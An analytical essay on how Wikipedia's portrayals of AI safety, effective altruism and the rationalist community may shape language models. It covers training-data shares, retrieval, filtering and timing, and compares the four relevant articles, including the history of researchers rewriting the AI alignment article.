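# How encyclopedias' portrayals of AI safety, effective altruism and rationalism reach language models

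## How an encyclopedia reaches a chatbot's answer

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text, and a chatbot is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer questions. Nearly every language model learns partly from Wikipedia, the encyclopedia that volunteers write and edit. Chatbots with a search tool can also consult Wikipedia while they answer. An editor who rewrites the opening of an article may therefore reach people who never read the article. It is hard to establish how much this matters, especially for subjects whose reputation is in dispute, such as AI safety, effective altruism and the rationalist community.

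AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing harm from AI systems, including catastrophic harm. It includes technical work, such as getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend (known as alignment), and political work, such as campaigning for laws on the most capable models. Researchers disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, and some critics say the whole discussion distracts from harms that AI already causes.

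Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good. It took shape around 2010, partly among philosophers in Oxford. Its donors have funded malaria prevention, campaigns for farmed animals, and work on risks to human survival, including risks from AI.

The rationalist community grew around two blogs. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009, and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander started Slate Star Codex in 2013. Members of the community write about how to reason well under uncertainty, and many of them worried about advanced AI long before most researchers did. The same people often post on LessWrong, give to EA charities and work in AI safety. They also write a great deal online.

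Framing is the choice of which facts about a subject come first, which are left out, and in what words they are told. Suppose that two encyclopedias opened their articles on effective altruism like this:

> Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to find the best ways to help others, and its donors have paid for malaria nets across Africa.

> Effective altruism is a movement popular among technology workers, and one of its best-known donors was Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a New York jury convicted of fraud in 2023.

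Both sentences are accurate, but someone who had read only about the malaria nets would get a very different idea of the movement from someone who had read only about the fraud. So testing a chatbot's factual accuracy can miss framing altogether.

### The routes

Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model. The developer assembles a pretraining corpus, a body of text that now often runs to trillions of words, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights, or parameters) so that the model gets better at predicting that text. Parametric knowledge is the information the model can then produce from those weights without looking anything up. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller set of text, such as sample answers the developer approves of.

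Any facts a model retains from an article in the corpus are held in its weights, not in a stored file. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and measured how much factual knowledge the weights could hold. They found a ceiling of about two bits per parameter. By their estimate, a seven-billion-parameter model could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. But reaching the ceiling took about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and with 100 exposures the models stored half as much.

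Real models of that size hold much less than the ceiling allows. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) drew on 20,000 Wikipedia pages and found that open models with seven to eight billion parameters could recall roughly half of the subjects sampled. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) reports that extra training on Wikipedia gave a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model no noticeable gain on question-answering tests. The model answered only about a third of the trivia questions correctly with or without the extra training. The paper takes the lack of gain as a sign that the model had already memorized much of the encyclopedia, but a model too small to hold any more would give the same result.

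Wikipedia also affects the corpus indirectly through quality filters, which are programs that keep or drop web pages based on how closely they resemble text judged good. Some developers have used Wikipedia, or the pages it cites, as their examples of good text. An encyclopedia's style can therefore influence which other pages about effective altruism a model is trained on, even if the model isn't trained on the encyclopedia's own article about effective altruism.

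Retrieval can bring an encyclopedia's text into an answer without the model having trained on it. As Rijo (2026) describes in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*, the chatbot searches the web, copies passages into its prompt next to the user's question, and builds a reply from them. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. In the proposed brief, it argues that training on copied text was probably fair use, but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not.

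Memory and retrieval interact. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), a study of how chatbots choose the pages they cite, asked the underlying models which brands and websites they would recommend with search switched off. With search on, the sites a model had named from memory had 1.6 times the odds of being cited as other sites at the same rank in the results. The questions were about products, so the figure may not apply to social movements. But the finding makes it plausible that a model pretrained heavily on Wikipedia is also more likely to cite it.

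### How fast an edit can act

Retrieval is the quick route, because a chatbot that fetches the live page can use an edit in its next answer. Wikimedia Enterprise (2026), the Wikimedia Foundation's paid data service, offers the current version of any article on request, a full snapshot every hour, and a stream of edits as they happen. Its partners include Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity. Their chatbots' answers may still be out of date, since a company may refresh its own copy less often than these feeds update, and a chatbot may answer without searching.

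A Wikipedia edit can reach a model through pretraining only after a developer downloads a new copy of Wikipedia, then trains and releases a new model. Even then, the model may reflect older text instead. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so the month with the lowest perplexity is the one the model matches best. The RedPajama model's corpus included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model best matched versions from mid-2019 because over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the rest of the corpus were older versions collected by web crawls.

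Upweighting a source, or showing it to the model more often than its size warrants, can correct this. Models trained on the Pile, an open corpus that repeats its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, sharply matched Wikipedia's March 2020 text. When Cheng and colleagues tested a version of the same model trained without the repeats, the sharp match disappeared and the best-fitting date moved earlier.

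This lag could leave a model with an outdated account of effective altruism. Bankman-Fried's company FTX collapsed in November 2022. If the lag for the movement's article matched the average in that test, a model like RedPajama would have been closer to a version written three years before the scandal, even though its developers had supplied one written after it. (The models in the test are old, and newer corpora may be cleaner.) An edit to one article should have almost no effect through quality filters, even in the long run, because a filter learns the general character of good text from a very large number of examples.

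### Two expectations

Some writers expect language models to pick up Wikipedia's framing, because training repeats its text and gives it extra weight. *For more reliable AI, academics should edit Wikipedia* (Finney and Baleta, 2025), a letter to *Nature*, argues that Wikipedia is a basic training and reference source, so its good and bad content will both have more influence as language models spread. (Baleta works for Wikimedia UK.) *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026), which is about a group of volunteers who add animal welfare material to Wikipedia articles, extends the argument to framing. It argues that a model learns which topics go together and how prominent each one is, so a section on welfare controversies in a fast-food chain's article will lead the model to associate the chain with those controversies, an association that would otherwise be weaker or absent.

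A handful of encyclopedia articles might instead have little effect on a chatbot's answers. Each article is several thousand words long, while LessWrong and the EA Forum hold tens of thousands of posts, most of them by people inside the movements. Newspapers also cover the movements. Fine-tuning then changes whatever tone the model picked up, since developers commonly train chatbots to sound even-handed on disputed subjects.

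In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, mixing seven parts of junk text with one part of useful text cut the models' capacity for the useful facts twentyfold at 100 exposures per fact. With 1,000 exposures, the loss was only 1.3-fold compared with junk-free training at 100 exposures. Repetition can therefore help a model learn from a small source even when most of its training text comes from elsewhere. Putting a special marker before every useful passage, much as one might put "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold, even though the models weren't told what the marker meant.

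Ordinary pretraining attaches no such labels, but models may still pick up some sense of the source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) found that starting a prompt with "en.wikipedia.org" made a model's output less toxic, even when the model was trained in the standard way. This is evidence that models learn to link a name with a manner of writing, but it is far from showing that they give Wikipedia's account of a subject more weight than a forum's. The junk experiment doesn't show this either, because its junk was irrelevant to the facts being tested. LessWrong posts about LessWrong offer a rival account of the same subject, and a test with invented birthdays doesn't show which account would prevail.

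Brazilek and colleagues estimate that, going by data volume alone, dilution might shrink the effect of an edit 15 to 30 times between their small experiments and a leading model. They put the real figure at two to five times, because developers upweight Wikipedia and because the facts in the edits also appear in news stories and company statements, but they did not measure it. If the same facts are all over the web, however, the model may learn them there, and the Wikipedia edit may add little.

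Studies disagree about how models weigh the passages they retrieve. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people and organisations, each credited to a made-up source. The models generally favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Repeating a less favoured source's claim could reverse this preference. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, found that models distinguished much less between sources. They asked 13 models for a number, told them that a named news site gave a different one, and recorded how far each model changed its answer. The site's reliability barely mattered. Its popularity had about twice the effect, which was still small.

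The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different things. Schuster and colleagues set two sources against each other on matters about which the models could have no prior information, while Ashkinaze and colleagues set one source against an answer the model had already given. Neither group tested an encyclopedia. Wikipedia is among the most visited sites in the world, and its fame might give it a slight advantage, but three forum pages repeating a different account could plausibly cancel that advantage.

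My own terms aside, the two expectations are compatible over part of their range.

If few people write about a subject, such as a small charity, the encyclopedia article may be most of a model's training text about it, and the article's framing should then carry over into the model's answers. Effective altruism and AI safety have a huge literature for and against them, so the encyclopedia's framing seems more likely to be diluted unless the chatbot retrieves the article.

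### Telling influence from coincidence

Cases as different as a training experiment and a chatbot's answer about charities can be compared by asking the same three questions. Does the model's wording or selection of facts match the encyclopedia's? Does it change when the encyclopedia changes? Could another source explain the match?

Shared wording is simple to check, because a long run of identical words rarely arises by chance. Checking for a shared selection of facts takes more work. One lists the facts in the article's opening and in rival accounts, then records which of them appear in the answer and in what order. The overlap then has to be compared with a baseline. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, 47% of ChatGPT's citations went to websites that its model had named for the same question without searching. The model's list for a different question still covered 25%, so the link is weaker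 than the 47% alone suggests.

If a model's answer changes when an encyclopedia article changes, that is better evidence of the article's influence than a resemblance between the two. To test for this, a researcher can train two copies of a model, one with an edit in its training data and one without, or ask a chatbot the same question before and after an article changes. The version-matching method in *Dated Data* could also be used to check which year's article on effective altruism a model predicts best. It would be unreliable for a single article, though, because the results began to become unstable when Cheng and colleagues cut their sample to 50 documents.

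The hardest part of tracing a chatbot's answer to an encyclopedia is ruling out other sources. Wikipedia's editors and language models draw on many of the same newspapers and books, so Wikipedia and a model can agree without either having influenced the other. A careful choice of comparison text helps. In one test, Brazilek and colleagues compared each animal welfare section with another section of the same article, which holds the article's popularity and much of its style constant. They acknowledge that this cannot separate the effect of the volunteers' framing from that of the topic, because animal welfare text by anybody else might have done the same. They measured how well models predict text and did not test chatbots' answers.

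Excluding Wikipedia's pages from a corpus does not necessarily remove its text. The Falcon models' web corpus excludes every page from wikipedia.org, but Cheng and colleagues still found Wikipedia text in it that had been copied onto other sites. The strongest evidence that a chatbot's answer traces back to Wikipedia would be a shared peculiarity, such as a mistake or an odd phrase that appeared in Wikipedia first.

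## How much of published training data is Wikipedia

In the early 2020s, developers who published their training mixtures typically took 1.5% to 5% of the text from Wikipedia and trained their models on it about three times. Olmo 3, a 2025 model with openly released training data, took 0.04% of its text from Wikipedia and trained on the average article less than once. Wikipedia still makes up a large share of corpora limited to openly licensed text, because they exclude most other text.

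These figures count tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Four English words make about five tokens. A pass, or epoch, is one complete run through a source during training. Developers upweight a source by giving it more passes than other sources.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, shows that English Wikipedia made up 0.6% of the tokens OpenAI had collected but 3% of the training mixture. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, fell from 82% of the collection to 60% of the mixture. OpenAI accepted that the model would slightly overfit the text it repeated in training, because it considered that text better.

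Other developers also gave Wikipedia extra weight. *The Pile* (2021) lists 22 sources for the corpus of that name, with Wikipedia among the most repeated. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes a Microsoft and Nvidia model whose training data took most of its sources from the Pile but weighted Wikipedia more heavily. In *LLaMA* (2023), Meta reports that its first Llama model was trained on most of its text once, but on Wikipedia and books about twice.

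Three newer corpora are documented well enough to compare. *Olmo 3* (2025) comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected English text that is openly licensed or out of copyright and trained two models on it, both called Comma. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar collection in many languages.

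| Model or corpus | Wikipedia text before repetition | Share of training mixture | Passes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3 billion tokens | 3% | 3.4 | *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* |
| The Pile, 2021 | 6.4 GiB | 1.5% | 3 | *The Pile* |
| Megatron-Turing NLG, 2022 | 4.2 billion tokens | 4.8% | 3.2 | *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* |
| First Llama, 2023 | 83 GB, in 20 languages | 4.5% | 2.45 | *LLaMA* |
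| Comma (1 trillion tokens), 2025 | 57 GB, with sister projects and talk pages | 8.6% | 6 | Kandpal and colleagues |
| Olmo 3, 2025 | 3.7 billion tokens, with Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.68 | *Olmo 3* |
| Common Corpus, 2026 | part of a 73-billion-token web collection | under 3.7% | depends on the model | Langlais and colleagues |

The last three rows include text from outside Wikipedia. Comma's figure covers eight Wikimedia Foundation projects, including the dictionary Wiktionary and the library Wikisource, so Wikipedia's articles alone make up less than 8.6%. Common Corpus's 3.7% is the combined share of Wikipedia, Wikisource, YouTube transcripts and the question-and-answer site StackExchange.

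### Why the share fell

Wikipedia's share fell from GPT-3 to Olmo 3 mostly because the rest of the training data grew. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Olmo 3's mixture has 5.93 trillion. If the Allen Institute had included its copy of Wikipedia three times, the share would still have been only 0.19%. The rest of the fall comes from the institute's decision not to repeat it.

The institute considered small, valuable sources unlikely to matter at that scale and preferred to save them for midtraining, a shorter stage after pretraining that uses selected text. Olmo 3's midtraining mixture has 100 billion tokens and no separate entry for Wikipedia articles, but 3% of it is a synthetic set of reading-comprehension questions and answers called Wiki To RCQA. This set has 3.0 billion tokens, more than the 2.5 billion from Wikipedia and Wikibooks in pretraining. Questions about a passage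 may preserve its choice of facts but lose their order and much of the wording, so it's unclear how much of an article's framing reaches the model.

Wikipedia had already lost its extra weight in OLMo 2, the previous generation. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a paper on testing whether a given text was in a model's training data, lists Wikipedia and Wikibooks as one of seven domains in the main OLMo 2 mixture. The models were trained for between 1 and 1.5 passes over the whole mixture. Both generations took their Wikipedia text from the institute's Dolma corpus. If OLMo 2 used the same 3.7 billion tokens, they made up about 0.09% of the mixture. Brazilek and colleagues' dilution estimate assumes instead that developers upweight Wikipedia.

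*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) used a 60-billion-token training mixture that was 6.0% Wikipedia, about 140 times Olmo 3's share. An experiment on a mixture like that would probably overstate how much an edited article affects a model trained on trillions of tokens.

The table has no row for a current leading commercial model. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues complained in *What's in My Big Data?* (2024) that the developers of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 had revealed little about the sources, size or contents of their training data. Meta gave percentages for each source of the first Llama's training data, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes changes to the mixture in general terms, such as more non-English text, more mathematics and less of the text Meta had come to consider poor.

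Even a fairly detailed account of training data can leave a lot out. *Motif 3* (2026) names the Nvidia datasets that supplied about 70% of the model's 12.5 trillion tokens, but notes that its list of sources isn't exhaustive. So for most commercial models, we can't tell whether training included several passes over Wikipedia, as in GPT-3, or less than one, as in Olmo 3. I would guess that Wikipedia's share of the largest models' training data is closer to its share in Olmo 3, because Wikipedia is small, but the number of passes could be anything.

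### What one article adds up to

GPT-3's figures are complete enough to calculate the weight of a single article, assumed here to have 5,000 words. GPT-3 splits text into tokens the same way as its predecessor, GPT-2, for which Langlais and colleagues measured 1.23 tokens per English word.

- 5,000 words × 1.23 tokens per word = 6,150 tokens
- 6,150 tokens × 3.4 passes ≈ 20,900 tokens
- 20,900 tokens ÷ 300 billion tokens ≈ 0.00000007

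The article makes up about one part in 14 million of the text used to train GPT-3, even counting repetition. It would make up about one part in 27 million in Comma's first training run and one part in 1.4 billion in Olmo 3, a hundredth of its share for GPT-3.

The Olmo figure is an average, so it doesn't show whether a particular article was included. The institute's pool held 6.67 million documents from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, but only 4.24 million of them contributed any text to the final mixture. More than a third of the pages were therefore missing from this source. The article on effective altruism could be among them, although the web pages in the corpus may contain a copy.

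### Why the topic's share matters more

A share of one in 14 million sounds negligible, but most of the other 14 million parts have nothing to do with the subject. When a model has to continue "Effective altruism is", the recipes and computer programs in its training text give it almost no guidance, while other texts about effective altruism give it a lot. The more useful quantity is the article's share of the text on its own topic:

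> topic share = (article's words × passes) ÷ (article's words × passes + other words on the topic × their passes)

The size of the whole corpus doesn't appear in this formula. Take a small charity with a 1,000-word Wikipedia article and 3,000 words about it elsewhere, which the model reads once. With GPT-3's 3.4 passes, the article supplies 3,400 of the 6,400 words that the model reads about the charity, or 53%. Now take effective altruism, with a 5,000-word article and, say, 20 million words elsewhere. The article supplies 17,000 words out of about 20 million, which is less than 0.1%. The charity's article is a fifth as long, but its topic share is some 600 times larger. (The word counts are invented. Only the number of passes comes from GPT-3.)

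The size of the corpus still has some effect, since junk text reduced retention in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments even at 100 exposures per fact. An article that gets 3.4 passes is far below that level, so a model may not retain a fact that appears nowhere else. The facts a model learns about effective altruism are mostly ones that many pages repeat, and Wikipedia accounts for a few of those repetitions.

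Wikipedia's share of the training text about effective altruism may vary with the specific question. Encyclopedia articles always begin by defining the subject, while forum posts rarely do because their readers already know what it is. Wikipedia and the sites that copy it might therefore supply a good part of the text that follows "Effective altruism is a", but almost none of the text on whether to donate now or invest and donate later. If so, Wikipedia's framing would show up more in a chatbot's one-sentence definition than in its answers to harder questions. This is a guess, but researchers could check it by counting how much of each kind of training text comes from Wikipedia and its copies.

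Corpus tables list the web as a single source, which makes it hard to count posts from LessWrong or the EA Forum. In Olmo 3, any such posts are among the 4.51 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. Elazar and colleagues counted pages by website in several corpora. In C4, an older corpus of about 365 million web pages, the *New York Times* site had the most pages, with less than 0.05% of the total, so neither forum can have had more than about 180,000.

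A rough calculation is more informative than that loose ceiling. Thirty thousand posts of 1,000 words each would total 30 million words, or 6,000 times the length of a 5,000-word article. If a developer's filters removed nine in ten posts, the remaining 3 million words would still be 600 times as many as in a single pass over the article. Wikipedia has many articles on these subjects, but even a hundred of that length would total only 500,000 words.

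*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a study of how models describe themselves, counted phrases in the Pile and Dolma 1.7 using infini-gram, a searchable index of large corpora. A researcher could use the same method to find every instance of "effective altruism" in Dolma's 2.6 trillion tokens, then sort the matches by source. The search is case-sensitive, so the study added up capitalised and lowercase forms. It treated Dolma 1.7 as only a stand-in for OLMo 2's actual mixture, and a count of references to AI safety, effective altruism and rationalism would need the same caution.

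Wikipedia's share of the text on a particular topic also makes the openly licensed corpora more interesting than their size suggests. Kandpal and colleagues excluded most newspapers and most of the ordinary web because the text isn't openly licensed, so much of the journalism and forum writing about effective altruism should be missing. Wikipedia probably makes up a far larger share of Comma's training text about the movement than of Olmo 3's. The corpus also includes talk pages, where editors argue about what an article should contain, so Comma could have learned from disputes over framing as well as from the finished articles. If Wikipedia's framing doesn't show in Comma's answers, I wouldn't expect to find it in the answers of a model trained on the whole web.

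### Influence through other pages

Wikipedia also affects which web pages go into training data. OpenAI filtered Common Crawl for GPT-3 by similarity to a range of reference texts it considered high-quality. For the first Llama, Meta trained a classifier to keep pages that resembled those Wikipedia cites, and it still used a classifier of this kind for Llama 3.

Training data can include much more text selected to resemble Wikipedia than text from Wikipedia itself. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) describes training a replica of a smaller GPT-3 model on 453 GB of English text. Wikipedia supplied 12 GB. Another 292 GB, almost two-thirds of the total, was web text "filtered to match the style of Wikipedia".

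In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) used word frequencies to test how strongly this sort of selection shapes a model. They ranked the documents in two web corpora by how well each one's vocabulary matched that of a set of seven benchmark tests. They then trained models with 1.34 billion parameters on the best-matching 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of each corpus, or on all of it. Every model was trained on 70 billion tokens, so only the selection differed.

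On one of the corpora, DCLM, accuracy on the seven tests rose each time the researchers made the selection stricter, almost exactly in line with the match in vocabulary. Accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend, so the stricter selection had produced a model better suited to the target rather than one that was simply better overall.

A filter that prefers Wikipedia-like pages should make a model better at predicting Wikipedia-like text, but the model won't necessarily adopt Wikipedia's views. Such a filter would probably keep formal essays for and against effective altruism and drop jokey comment threads on either side. Its effect on framing would come from who tends to write formally. Academics and journalists might make up more of the training data, and people who post informally less, whatever their opinions.

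The standard for good text has since changed in some corpora. The Allen Institute trained Olmo 3's quality filter on examples of instructions, chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The web pages that scored best could then appear in training up to seven times. A blog post that reads like a helpful chatbot reply could appear ten times as often as the average Wikipedia article. Long explanatory posts on LessWrong might score well.

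Developers can also rewrite pages instead of choosing among them. For its Nemotron-CC corpus, Nvidia had a language model rephrase low-quality web pages in the style of Wikipedia. Motif 3's training data includes later versions of that corpus. Nvidia's collection supplied 70% of the model's training tokens, but that share also includes code, mathematics and web pages that weren't rewritten, so it doesn't measure how much of the text has an encyclopedic style.

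Rephrasing spreads Wikipedia's tone without its choice of facts. If a blog post calls effective altruism a cult and mentions only its scandals, a rewritten version might drop the insult but keep the scandals, in calm prose that sounds like a reference work. Someone reading the output of a model trained on that version could easily mistake the tone for Wikipedia's influence. Tone is therefore weak evidence of an answer's source, and the selection of facts is better evidence.

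A source can matter in a third way, through the web address attached to its text. Gao and colleagues put each page's web domain at the top of its text for the first 90% of training, then left it off for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the test results of ordinary training with a third less data. The label could also steer the trained model, as when adding an invented address, "factquizmaster.com", to a prompt improved its answers to general-knowledge questions.

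Training improved about as much when the researchers replaced each address with a meaningless code. The benefit seems to come from marking which pages share a source, not from the site's reputation. This fits with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, in which an unexplained marker also helped. A model may therefore learn more from a source that has proved useful, but these results don't show which of two rival accounts it would repeat.

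### The article on the day of the copy

A corpus contains a Wikipedia article as it stood on a particular date. Meta took the first Llama's Wikipedia text from copies dated June to August 2022, a few months before FTX collapsed, so nothing in that text could connect effective altruism with the collapse. The Allen Institute's copy dates from March 2023, after the collapse but before Bankman-Fried was convicted that November. That copy was more than two and a half years old when Olmo 3 came out. Kandpal and colleagues used a copy from March 2025.

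The web pages in a corpus can be newer than its copy of Wikipedia. Olmo 3's web pages run to the end of 2024, and Meta added recent web text late in Llama 3's training to update the model's knowledge. If the web text includes crawled copies of Wikipedia, the training data may contain two versions of the same article, as RedPajama's did.

The Allen Institute's method makes this less likely, because it keeps only the most recently crawled page in each group of near-identical pages. But if editors have rewritten an article heavily, as they tend to do with articles on disputed movements, the old and new versions may no longer be near-identical, and both can stay in.

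Anyone who edits Wikipedia to influence models depends partly on lucky timing, because Kandpal and colleagues kept only the latest version of each page. If a disputed sentence was in the article on the day of the March 2025 copy, and the page survived filtering, the first Comma model was trained on it six times. If another editor had removed the sentence the day before, it could have appeared in the model's training data only through the talk page or elsewhere in the corpus.

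## What Wikipedia says about AI alignment, effective altruism and the rationalists

AI safety researchers wrote much of Wikipedia's article on AI alignment, and it reads like an insider's introduction to the field. Wikipedia's articles on effective altruism, LessWrong and the rationalist community rely more on journalists and give more space to scandals. The table describes the four articles as they stood in late 2026.

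| Article | Opening | Controversies in the body | Main kinds of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | Steering AI systems toward intended goals, preferences or ethical principles | Whether advanced AI would seek power or be hard to align | Research papers, textbooks, researchers' public statements |
| Effective altruism | A movement for "impartially calculating benefits and prioritizing causes" | FTX, sexual misconduct, neglect of political change, the influence of rich donors | Philosophers' books and essays, newspapers and magazines, the movement's own websites |
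| LessWrong | A community blog and forum about reasoning, decision-making and AI | Roko's basilisk, neoreaction, the Zizians | Newspapers and magazines, a book by the journalist Tom Chivers, LessWrong's own posts and surveys |
| Rationalist community | A movement that formed around a group of blogs | Comparisons to a cult, tolerance of racist and neoreactionary ideas, members' mental health crises, the Zizians | Newspapers and magazines, Chivers's book |

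Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment that a LessWrong user posted in 2010. It imagines an otherwise friendly future AI that tortures simulations of people who heard of the idea but didn't help build the AI. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for five years, and the ban made it famous. Neoreaction is an anti-democratic political philosophy that attracted some of LessWrong's early participants. The Zizians are a splinter group of rationalists who became widely known in 2025 for their suspected involvement in four murders.

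### What comes first

The introduction to a Wikipedia article probably has more influence than the same number of words further down. The researcher who led the rewrite of the AI alignment article reminded other contributors that most readers spend less than a minute on a page. Position should matter less to a model, because pretraining covers the whole article, but other pages sometimes copy only the introduction. Wikipedia's article on the rationalist community includes the whole introduction from the effective altruism article, with its sentences on FTX and sexual misconduct. A model trained on crawled copies of both pages gets that text twice, once in an article about a different movement.

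The current introduction to Wikipedia's effective altruism article is 311 words long. Its last paragraph, 73 words or just under a quarter of the total, is criticism. One 31-word sentence covers FTX. The LessWrong article's introduction has a similar balance, with 29 of its 135 words on Roko's basilisk, neoreaction and the Zizians, also at the end. The introduction to the rationalist community article contains no criticism, although the body of that article is probably the harshest of the four.

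The introduction to Wikipedia's article on AI alignment covers the disagreement over catastrophic risk in one short sentence, "These risks remain debated." Just before that, it lists people who have warned of the danger, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The article later names 16 computer scientists who have pointed out risks from misaligned AI and four who are sceptical. The 16 include Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, who both died decades before the present debate. These lists are good evidence that serious people are worried, but they don't show how many researchers agree with them, and a language model could easily learn the 16-to-4 ratio along with the names.

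The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is one of the four sceptics who, according to the article, have argued that human-level AI is far off, that it would not seek power, or that it will not be hard to align. In March 2023 a reader pointed out to the editors that Marcus had written that we are "a long way from knowing" how to build machines with human values. The reader thought Marcus was better described as a moderate who worries about alignment. Wikipedia's sentence is still defensible, because it joins the three claims with "or" and Marcus may be listed only for the claim about timing. But a model that learned from it might report that Marcus thinks alignment is easy. That would be weak evidence that the model got its account from Wikipedia, since newspapers often call Marcus a sceptic too.

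### The same facts in different articles

An answer can also depend on which article a chatbot uses. The articles on LessWrong and the rationalist community both cover neoreaction. The LessWrong article says that Yudkowsky has strongly rejected it and that 28 of 3,060 respondents to a 2016 survey of users (0.92%) called themselves neoreactionaries. It also mentions a critic who connects Roko's basilisk and a blog by a LessWrong participant to a new kind of fascism. The article on the rationalist community includes neither the survey figure nor Yudkowsky's rejection. Instead it quotes the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus, who wrote in *The New Yorker* that rationalists "have given safe harbor to some genuinely egregious ideas".

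The figure and the quotation are compatible, because a forum can have very few neoreactionary members and still be unusually willing to argue with them. But someone who read only the survey result would probably think the association unfair, while someone who read only Lewis-Kraus would think it central to the movement.

The two articles also differ on how close the rationalists are to effective altruism. The rationalist community article lists effective altruism among several "heavily overlapping" communities. The LessWrong article reports that 31% of effective altruists surveyed in 2014 had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, but that the share had fallen to 8.2% by 2020. A chatbot could tell a user from these figures, but not from the word "overlapping", that LessWrong had become much less important as a way into effective altruism.

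The articles' sources affect how easily anyone could trace a chatbot's answer to Wikipedia. The effective altruism article cites a 2015 *Vox* profile of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and a 2023 *Time* investigation of sexual misconduct six times each. A model that mentions the *Time* allegations may have learned of them from the magazine rather than from Wikipedia.

### How researchers rewrote the AI alignment article

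The rewriting of Wikipedia's AI alignment article started in August 2020 with a proposal on its discussion page, *Talk:AI alignment*. A user called SoerenMind suggested a new article on alignment that would be more technical than the existing ones and focus less on superintelligent AI. SoerenMind disclosed an affiliation with a machine learning group at Oxford and experience in four AI safety labs, and added that some of those groups might represent views on the topic.

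The regular editors were welcoming. One warned that there was little peer-reviewed literature on alignment. Another replied that studying a subject professionally isn't in itself a conflict of interest, and that much of the existing text was too difficult for most readers. In the end SoerenMind rewrote the existing article, then about the "AI control problem", and editors later renamed it.

SoerenMind posted a draft in January 2021 and planned to publish it about a week later unless someone objected. An editor approved it but wanted to put back some well-known ideas from outside the field, such as "Just unplug it" and Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The late-2026 article does mention the Three Laws, in a sentence about designers who might write ethical rules for machines, but mainly as an idea for experts to correct. The next sentence gives the computer scientists Stuart Russell and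 Peter Norvig's objection that no one could anticipate every disastrous way a machine might pursue its objective.

Another editor complained that the many papers without peer review made the article seem "puffed-up". SoerenMind removed many of them, along with the claims that depended on them, and defended the rest partly by pointing out that they came from leading researchers at places like OpenAI and DeepMind. This was reasonable, since much important AI research never appears in a journal. It also meant that people who worked on alignment supplied most of the article's account of why alignment matters.

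A second, larger rewrite followed in 2022. In a plan for it, SoerenMind described a field that had moved from philosophy to "technical research and real-world impact", and proposed organising the article around the problems that alignment researchers were working on. These included outer alignment (giving a system the right goal) and inner alignment (making sure the system adopts it). The late-2026 article still makes that distinction. In May 2023 a user on the discussion page called alignment "only a specific theory of technology and society used by a small group". If that user had written the introduction, it would have presented alignment to models trained on it as a school of thought instead of a branch of engineering.

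SoerenMind announced the result on LessWrong on 29 May 2023. The date comes from *ai alignment intro materials*, a list of posts on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum. The contributors included the researchers Mantas Mazeika, Gavin Leech and Richard Ngo, two people from the Center for AI Safety, a copy editor and other Wikipedia volunteers. About 20,000 people had read the article in the previous month, and Bengio had cited it. In the announcement, SoerenMind asked anyone who edited the article to follow Wikipedia's rules and keep it short.

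Some LessWrong users worried about future edits. One thought Wikipedia's neutrality rules would almost certainly introduce vague wording and awkward attempts at balance, though with little overall effect. The same commenter saw a 70% chance that the subject would attract at least one determined hostile editor and, if it did, a 70% chance that this person would make sustained efforts on less-watched articles, or 49% for both. The commenter put the chance of a coordinated group at 30%, and advised citing good sources because citations tend to survive when other editors rewrite the text around them. Another user noted that the article didn't discuss people who might build a misaligned AI on purpose.

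More than three years later, the worst of these predictions hasn't come true for the main article. It has a banner questioning its style, but it still presents alignment much as alignment researchers would. The article is also out of date. It cites a 2021 report to say that current AI systems have limited ability to plan over long periods, and a chatbot that repeated this in late 2026 would badly understate what AI agents can do.

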